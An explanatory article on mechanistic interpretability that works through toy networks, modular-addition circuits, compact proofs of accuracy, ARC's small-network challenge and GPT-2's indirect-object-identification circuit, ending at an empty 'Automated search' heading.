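# From learned features to behaviour: how explanations of neural networks are built and tested

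## What must be connected to explain a behaviour from inside a network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the network does well on a set of examples. The finished network may translate text or write software without anyone having written down the method it uses. Researchers start from a behaviour, meaning a regularity in the output that a person can state and measure without looking inside the network, and try to trace it to internal signals and how they interact.

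In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and loss value, and they attribute the difficulty of explaining a network to its complexity. Even for one sentence, a full record of a large model's activity is a very long list of numbers. An explanation has to be much shorter than that list and still be true of the network.

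The present research programme goes back largely to *Zoom In* (2020), an essay from OpenAI by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues about the image classifier InceptionV1. The essay made three claims, which it labelled speculative: networks are built from understandable features, weights connect these features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Its best example was a family of neurons that detect curves. Images optimised to excite these neurons showed curves, as did the photographs that excited them most. The team also read a curve-detecting procedure off the weights and largely reproduced it with weights set by hand. The evidence for the third claim was only anecdotal. A year later, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to transformers, the kind of network behind language models, beginning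 with toy versions of at most two layers.

### The working parts of a transformer

A transformer language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each layer in turn then updates these vectors. Any vector computed along the way is called an activation vector, and each number in it is an activation.

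Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream. Components read from it and add their outputs to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself.

Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) both write to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, uses them to sum transformed versions of the tokens' vectors, and adds the result to the stream at the current token. An MLP is a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. Each neuron compares the stream with a learned pattern, passes the result through a nonlinear function to get its activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream.

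After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Since the final vector is a sum, the logits are sums too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write them as the sum of direct contributions from every head, every MLP and the original token vector. The models also rescale their vectors between steps, so this split is exact only if one holds the scale fixed. This additivity is a large part of why researchers can hope to analyse a transformer one component at a time.

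Researchers often use the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to study a task called indirect object identification (IOI). If the vocabulary held only two tokens, with a logit of 3 for "Mary" and 1 for "John", softmax would give them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that actually follows, so it would be about 0.13 if that token were "Mary". If an edit inside the network then made the two logits equal, the logit difference would fall from 2 to 0 and the loss would rise to 0.69.

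Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the whole distribution before the edit, P, with the one after it, Q, by summing P × ln(P/Q) over the tokens. Here it is about 0.33. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it can be calculated without a correct answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference for locating important parts, partly because it also detects components that make the right answer less likely.

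### Features, circuits and simplified models

A feature is an internal signal that researchers think represents some property of the input or the upcoming output. It may be a single neuron, a direction (a weighted combination of many activations), or a unit in a dictionary that a second network learned in order to describe the first network's activations. A feature has a numerical value on each input, and its label is a hypothesis about which property it represents.

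Neurons are hard to use as the units of an explanation, though convenient, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can interpret individually.

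The best-known proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. How far real networks do this is still disputed, but it is mathematically possible. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one number. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0), and the network stores h = f₁ − f₂. A simple nonlinear readout estimates f₁ as the positive part of h and f₂ as the positive part of −h. This fails only when both features are on, because h is then 0 and both are read as off. The readout recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 89% when p is 0.1 and 99% when p is 0.01, so rare features can share space with little loss. A purely linear readout never recovers more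 than 50%, however rare the features are.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two features lie on perpendicular directions turned 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap.

A circuit is a subset of the network's parts, together with their connections, that someone claims produces a given behaviour. A simplified model is anything easier to follow than the network and supposed to compute the same thing: a short algorithm, a circuit with everything else cut away, a sparser network. Explaining a behaviour means joining these pieces into a chain with three links:

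- what each feature responds to
- how the features combine into a computation simple enough to follow
- how that computation yields the behaviour in the original network.

An explanation can fail at any step. Well-labelled features don't explain a behaviour without an account of how they interact, and an algorithm that gives the right answers may still differ from what the network does. Zhao (2026) insists in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a mechanistic explanation always concerns one behaviour on one range of inputs, so an account of how a model copies names does not by itself explain how it recalls facts.

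### Ablation, patching and steering in a three-unit network

Three kinds of edit do most of the work of testing these links, and an invented network is small enough to show each in full. It scores phrases from film reviews. Its inputs are p, which is 1 if the phrase contains a word of praise, and n, which is 1 if it contains a negation; otherwise they are 0. It has three units, each of which outputs 0 whenever its sum would be negative:

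- A = p
- B = p + n − 1
- C = n

The score is 2A − 4B + 0C.

| Phrase | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "not good" | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| "long" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not long" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The behaviour to explain is that negation turns praise into criticism. A responds to praise and adds to the score. B responds to negated praise and subtracts twice what A adds, so the score changes sign exactly when someone negates a word of praise. The circuit consists of A, B and their connections.

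**Ablation** removes a part's contribution. Setting B to zero changes "not good" from −2 to 2 and leaves "good" at 2, so the negation no longer has any effect. Setting A to zero changes "good" from 2 to 0 and "not good" from −2 to −4. Setting C to zero changes nothing.

B can also be replaced with values other than zero. Replacing it with its average over the four phrases, 0.25, gives both "good" and "not good" a score of 1. But B is never 0.25 on any of the phrases, and this is a general weakness of averages. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of points on a circle, whose average lies at the centre and not on the circle. Taking the value from a run on another input avoids the problem but requires finding a suitable input.

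**Patching** copies an activation from one run into another. Let "good" be the clean input, with a score of 2, and "not good" the corrupted one, with −2. Copying B's clean value, 0, into the corrupted run brings the score from −2 back to 2. Zhao expresses such results as a fraction of the gap between the runs:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 1.

For A the fraction is 0, since A equals 1 in both runs and the copy changes nothing. A can still be important, because a patch can only detect what differs between the two inputs. With "long" as the corrupted input, copying A raises the score from 0 to 2, a fraction of 1, and copying B does nothing.

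What a patch tests also depends on its direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the clean values were necessary for it. In the toy network, copying B's value from the "not good" run into the "good" run drops the score from 2 to −2, so B passes both tests for this pair.

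**Steering** adds a feature's direction to the activations. Adding 1 to B on "good" gives −2, the same as a real negation. Adding 2 gives −6, lower than any phrase in the table. Adding 1 to B on "long" gives −4 by creating a state that no phrase can produce, negated praise without praise. Steering therefore shows what a direction can do to the output, but not whether the network ever uses it that way, because the edit bypasses whatever would normally switch the feature on.

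### From a readable signal to an organised mechanism

It is easy to draw stronger conclusions from results like these than they support. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare interpretability with neuroscience, which faced the same problem decades earlier, and distinguish several inferences that researchers tend to conflate.

A network can contain information that it does not use. Unit C tracks negation perfectly, so a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property off activations) would score 100% on it, yet the network ignores C. This also happens outside toy examples: Hu and colleagues cite work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. In their position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point about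 refusals. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, that layer does not necessarily compute the refusal, since something earlier may drive both the activations and the refusal.

An intervention shows whether a part matters, but it may not show what the part does. The result of ablating B is equally consistent with B detecting negation and with B detecting negated praise. Telling these apart requires an input for which they predict different results, such as "not long". A negation detector would fire on this input and bring the score to −4, but B stays at 0.

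This inference can be badly wrong, because silencing a brain area can disrupt a behaviour that the animal can produce without it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues injected a silencing drug into a brain area called Nif in five adult zebra finches. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, and their songs resembled the babble of juveniles. When the team permanently destroyed Nif in five other birds, those birds resumed singing two days later, much as before and with no practice in between. Nif therefore wasn't essential to the song, though the injections alone would have suggested it was.

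The explanation lay downstream of Nif, in HVC, which receives excitatory input from Nif and is thought to generate the song's timing. Recordings showed that HVC activity collapsed as soon as Nif was gone and recovered over the following hours and days. Silencing Nif had disabled HVC, which could do its job without Nif once it had adjusted. Researchers can't watch for a similar recovery in an ablated network because its weights stay fixed, though later components sometimes compensate within the same run. The score of −4 after the ablation of A has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The ablation left the output with a combination of signals that no phrase produces, and the score partly reflects that.

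An explanation can give every part its correct role and still not show how the parts are connected. Suppose B took praise from A instead of from the input, so that B = A + n − 1. All three units and the score would keep the same values on every phrase. Ablating B would also have the same effect in both versions, but ablating A would have different effects. On "not good", the original network would give −4 because B would still be active, while in the rewired network B would be inactive too and the score would be 0.

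Hu and colleagues give a biological example of this from mice planning a movement. Silencing a motor area in one hemisphere disturbed the planning activity there, which then quickly recovered. After silencing in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the end of the planning period. This contrast suggested that the two halves were partly redundant and that either could restore the other. In both cases the evidence comes from disturbing one part and measuring the others. An experimenter who ablates A and records B as well as the score can see directly which of the two networks is being studied.

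## What does a complete explanation look like in a small network?

The film-review network was easy to explain because its formulas were given from the start. Some of the most complete explanations of trained networks are for networks that do modular addition. Such a network takes two whole numbers a and b, both smaller than p, and outputs the remainder after dividing a + b by p. People do this with p = 12 when they work out that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. There are only p × p possible inputs, so researchers can check an explanation on all of them.

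Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It read prompts of the form "a b =" and gave its answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

### Addition as rotation

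The trained network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle, and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/p, and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers go round the circle once in their usual order, and with k = 2 each step is twice as long, so they go round twice.

Products of these values then give the point for the sum:

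cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A full turn brings the point back to where it was, which takes care of the remainder. Finally, the network compares this point with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so this score peaks at the correct c. The network can make the comparison just by applying fixed weights, cos(wc) and sin(wc), to two signals it has already computed.

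Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, for which the correct answer is 1. With k = 1 each step is 51.4 degrees, so 3 becomes (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The products give

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62

sin(w(a + b)) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78

and (0.62, 0.78) is the point for 1. The scores for all seven answers, at each of the three distinct frequencies, are:

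| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

Any one frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but by only 0.38. Adding the three together raises the lead to 3.5, because the wrong answers that score highest are different for each frequency. Combining frequencies matters more when p is large. For p = 113, a single frequency would give the nearest wrong answers a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer.

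### The evidence for each link

Nanda and colleagues wanted to find out what the network's signals respond to, so they applied a Fourier transform to the weights that turn each number into a vector. A Fourier transform splits a sequence into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Attention weights and neuron activations also rose and fell periodically as a and b changed.

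The team then fitted the algorithm's formulas to the network's weights, activations and logits. If the network uses this algorithm, the weights from the neurons to the logits should consist of a cosine and a sine wave at each of the five frequencies, ten patterns in all. Fitting these ten patterns left a residual of less than 0.55% of the size of the weights. The neurons' activations along the ten matching directions were close to multiples of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93% to 98% of the variance. A sum of five cos(w(a + b − c)) terms explained 95% of the variance in the logits across all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c.

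The team used ablations to test whether the network depends on these patterns. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the remainder was slightly harmful noise. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

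The account of the neurons is weaker. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made from products of sines and cosines at one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. But an MLP neuron applies ReLU, the same cut-off at zero as in the film-review network, to a weighted sum, so it cannot multiply two inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, object that the earlier work described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how its neurons turn the inputs into the outputs.

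### Why test accuracy jumped

The same network showed grokking, a delayed and sudden improvement on examples outside the training set. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other pairs. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%.

Because they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could track how it formed, using two measures. For restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the logits, to measure how well the circle method works by itself. For excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and measured performance on the training pairs. A network that has memorised its answers should still do well on this second measure, because memorised answers do not depend on a few particular frequencies.

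For the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, as expected from memorisation. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it rose, while the training and test losses hardly changed. During this phase the network came to rely on the circle method while retaining its memorised answers. The jump came in the third phase, from 9,400 to 14,000, when the sum of squared weights dropped sharply. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, which favoured the circle method because it needs smaller weights than memorisation. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, which supports this explanation.

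So the sudden change in the network's behaviour followed a gradual change inside it. But the measures rely on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and the team could not predict when a sudden change would happen.

### A second way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers with p = 59 and found a different procedure in some of them. They called the procedure just described the Clock. It has to multiply signals, which attention can do because it scales one set of values by another. A version they trained with constant attention weights learned what they called the Pizza algorithm.

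The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. For 3 and 5 with p = 7, the average is (−0.56, −0.27), which lies at an angle of 205.7 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 411.4, or 51.4 after a full turn, and this is the position of 1. The doubling requires only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can produce absolute values easily. The resulting score for each answer is

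|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the average's distance from the centre of the circle, and it lets us tell the two algorithms apart from their outputs alone. The sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all leave remainder 1 when divided by 7. At frequency 1, the Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for all three, whereas the Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. The Pizza's score is lowest for 2 + 6 because those numbers sit almost opposite each other, so their average falls near the centre, where its direction is hard to determine.

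The logits of the constant-attention network had this dependence on a − b. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's logits and the Clock formula explained 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed like decent support for the Clock. The network was 32.8% accurate with only one circle kept and 91.4% accurate with three, so the circles partly compensate for one another's weaknesses. The standard transformer still reached 100% accuracy with three circles.

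The team then trained many networks with attention partway between constant and learned. As attention became more flexible, the algorithm the networks usually learned changed abruptly from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, this change required more flexible attention. But by the team's strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks had circular representations, and between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers did. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left mostly unexplained.

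Yip and colleagues later filled the gap in the MLP for Pizza networks. In the network they studied most closely, each neuron receives a wave shifted by some angle φ, and its output weights form a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The shifts are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is then like adding up thin rectangles to estimate the area under a curve, and the area is known:

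∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

with φ running over a full circle. No single neuron doubles the angle, but many neurons with evenly spread shifts do so together. The same pattern held in another 150 transformers.

### One algorithm or two?

The discovery of two algorithms for the same task seemed to conflict with the claim in *Zoom In* that similar circuits form in different networks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both algorithms are versions of a more general procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

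The exact theorem identifies a number by its remainders. A number below 91 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13 can only be 10. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a frequency can still narrow down the answer. In the table above, the scores are positive for 0, 1 and 2 when k = 1, and for 1, 4 and 5 when k = 2. Only 1 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such groups approximate cosets, and they prove that neurons with wave-shaped inputs are active only on these groups or combinations of them.

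They also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, their bound implies that four frequencies chosen at random have at least an even chance of giving the correct answer a lead of more than 0.4 over every other answer. For a p of one million, twelve would be enough for a lead of more than 1.2. The number of frequencies they counted in trained networks grew at about this rate.

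When the team replaced neurons with fitted waves in MLPs and transformers of one to four layers, the networks usually kept full accuracy. Networks trained with a modulus of 66, which is not prime, tended to use frequencies that produce exact groups. It remains unexplained why an MLP with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding uses all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus, while adding a layer or a learned embedding cuts this to a handful.

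In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) deny that the two architectures learn different circuits. They studied the inputs to the neurons in 703 networks with one hidden layer. These inputs formed a filled disc in both Clock and Pizza architectures, as expected from averaging points on a circle. The Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example also produced a disc. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. A network that received a and b side by side, without adding their vectors, produced a doughnut-shaped surface, and the disc is a flattened version of that surface.

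This weakens the case for two separate algorithms, but the outputs of Zhong's two example networks did differ. The correct logit depended strongly on a − b in one and much less in the other. Whether the two networks count as running the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description is meant to keep. This is a small example of a wider problem, which is that several explanations can fit one network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without having to state the algorithm.

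A mechanism can look complicated only because of the coordinates used to describe it. Networks trained on modular multiplication appeared to use every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they appeared this way because the analysis used the Fourier transform suited to addition. With p = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 after taking remainders, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁶, which leaves remainder 1, just as 15 does. Once the analysis reorders the numbers by exponent, the network's waves have only a few frequencies and the method reduces to addition on a circle.

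Something similar occurs in at least one large language model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B used circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 for ordinary sums. The model used the same circles to answer questions such as which month comes six months after August.

### Writing the weights by hand

Someone who understands a mechanism should be able to choose weights that implement it without training a network. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) does this for modular addition of two numbers, a and b. Each ReLU neuron gets cosine weights at some frequency, with one random shift for a and another for b, and its output weights follow a cosine shifted by the sum of the two. The paper proves that the probability of the network giving the right remainder approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The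 method therefore works with ReLU neurons, but a given trained network may not use it.

In an older example from vision, Cammarata and colleagues replaced the learned curve detectors in InceptionV1, a trained image classifier, with detectors they had written themselves (*Curve Circuits*, 2021). Earlier units that detect short segments lying along the curve excite each detector, and units that detect segments at conflicting angles inhibit it. Rotating this pattern gives detectors for the other orientations. This replacement is a harder test than checking whether the handmade detectors resemble the learned ones, because the later layers have to work with the handmade signals. However, it covers only one family of features and doesn't explain how the classifier uses curves to recognise an object.

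### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but this takes a great deal of computation. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof, with a bound nearly as high as the exact accuracy.

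Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, so for the input 5, 9, 8, 3, the 9 gets about 77% of the attention and the 8 gets about 22%.

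Unlike an ordinary ablation, a proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that would hurt accuracy most. The guarantee therefore falls whenever the explanation omits something that could matter. The team wrote 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
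| Separate the network's paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the attention pattern | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with cruder treatment of small variations | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second strategy works because the head outputs a weighted mixture of its input numbers. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three distinct numbers each, it is also right on the sequences that mix them. Checking only the simpler sequences cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third strategy uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, so it doesn't have to go through all the three-number cases.

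The proofs in the last two rows take about the same computation, but their guarantees differ by a factor of two. The better one uses the fact that some quantities barely vary, and bounds their averages separately from the small deviations. Similarly, proofs that assumed attention followed one simple pattern gave higher guarantees for the trained networks whose attention was close to such a pattern, although the correlation was only moderate (R² of 0.41 in the clearest case).

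The method breaks down when it can't rule out that small errors add up. To shorten the proofs further, the team simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately. Each simplification introduced a small error, and in the actual network these errors largely did not reinforce one another. But no one could explain why, so the team had to assume the worst combination. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. They were also unable to shorten the part of the proof about copying, even though the copying is easy to describe in words.

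Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to the MLP in modular addition. Checking the MLP by brute force means running it on every pair of inputs. The integral formula instead gave them a useful limit on its error in time proportional to the number of weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading mechanistic explanations, however researchers arrived at them, because this method favours explanations that are both accurate and simple.

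### Tiny networks that resist explanation

Gross and colleagues suggest that estimates of typical behaviour might succeed where worst-case guarantees fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, works on such estimates. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, which shows how quickly full explanation becomes difficult as networks grow.

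For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. In practice, ARC asks whether this estimate is as precise as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Its stricter standard, surprise accounting, adds up the surprise, in bits, of every coincidence the explanation relies on. By this standard, an explanation is complete if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits training put into the weights.

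The networks ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. The smallest handles two numbers and has ten weights. ARC built a perfect version by hand. One of its two hidden units ends up holding x₁ − x₀ when that is positive, and the other holds x₀ − x₁ when that is positive. The trained weights have the same signs as the hand-built ones, and analysing the six regions where the network is linear gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating that rate by sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples. The coincidences came to about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match for the amount of selection during training.

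The next network has 32 weights, takes a sequence of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and believes it more or less understands this network. Going through the regions one by one does not scale, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

The network with 432 weights reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and is 95.3% accurate. ARC could identify the roles of five neurons. One approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest input, or zero if all were negative, and another stores how much the latest input raised that maximum. The other three combine these signals, and two of them compute the largest number leaving out one particular position. ARC extended this idea to design a 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate, but the design does not explain how the trained network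 works, because most of the trained network's neurons have no counterpart in it. The trained network's other 11 neurons are mostly densely connected, and the approximation errors grow with each more complex neuron, much as they did in the compact proofs.

Size is evidently not the main obstacle. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed has more than 200,000 weights, but a few waves account for most of what they do. No comparable regularity has turned up in ARC's account of the 432-weight network. When ARC published the collection, it said that an estimate for this network as good as sampling would be a major research breakthrough, and set the problem as an open challenge. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described networks of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully, and proposed matching the accuracy of sampling as a practical first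 target.

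## How do interventions show that a circuit produces a behaviour?

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, which later researchers have used more than any other to test their methods. The team generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases.

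### From the repeated name to the answer

A model can solve the task by listing the names, dropping any that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. According to Wang and colleagues, the heads do this in three stages.

In the first stage, duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Other heads reach the same result in two steps. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", and induction heads at the second "John" then attend to "went". Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences by predicting that whatever followed a token before will follow it again. Here their output indicates the position of the first "John".

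The second stage takes place at the final word, "to". S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend mostly to the second "John" and bring the information about the repetition to the end of the prompt. Every attention head computes a query at the current token and a key at each token up to that point, and attends most to the tokens whose keys match the query. The information from the S-inhibition heads changes the queries of the next heads, the name mover heads, so that they match the keys of "John" less well.

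In the third stage, the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. To check that they copy names in general, the team calculated what each one would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about a token to the next position |
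| Duplicate token | 3 | Point from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same by way of "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the model's loss when it is wrong by making its predictions less confident.

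### What the S-inhibition heads pass on

The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from "John" by passing on the name itself, the position of its first occurrence, or both. To find out, the team ran the model on prompts altered to change either which name was repeated or the position of its first occurrence, then copied these four heads' outputs into the run on the original prompt.

The results are easiest to compare as patching scores, (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted). Let the corrupted prompt be the one in which Mary does the giving, so that "John" is the right answer. The two names have simply changed roles, so if the clean logit difference is 3.55, the corrupted one should be about −3.55. With the heads' outputs taken from that prompt, the difference was −3.16, which gives

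(−3.16 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 0.05.

Changing only these four heads therefore moved the model 95% of the way to the opposite answer. The same formula gives these scores for all the combinations:

| Position signal | Name signal | Logit difference | Patching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 | 1.00 |
| Original | Random name | 2.45 | 0.85 |
| Original | Inverted | 1.77 | 0.75 |
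| Inverted | Original | −0.99 | 0.36 |
| Inverted | Random name | −1.96 | 0.22 |
| Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 | 0.05 |

The position and name signals both affect the logit difference, but position has the larger effect. Adding or subtracting 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name predicts the logit difference with an average error of 7% of the original value.

### Path patching

Patching a head shows its total effect, including its effects through later heads. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads influence each other directly, so they developed path patching, which changes a signal only along chosen connections.

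Direct and total effects can differ greatly even in the film-review network. In the rewired version, where B takes its information about praise from A, ablating A on "not good" also switches B off, and the score rises from −2 to 0. Setting A to 0 only on its direct connection to the score leaves B at 1, and the score falls to −4. Removing A therefore has a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of +2.

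In GPT-2 small, path patching starts with two ordinary runs, one on the original prompt and one on an altered prompt with three unrelated names. The researchers choose a sending head and one or more receivers. They then rerun the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the altered run and all other heads held at their original values, and record the input the receivers would get. Finally, they run the original prompt again, give the receivers this recorded input, and let everything after them compute normally.

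The team worked backwards from the output. They first took the final logits as the receiver. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10, the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching two others, the negative name movers, raised it. The team then took the name movers' queries as the receivers and identified four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", as the proposed mechanism predicts. Tracing back one more step led to the duplicate token and induction heads.

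### Automated search

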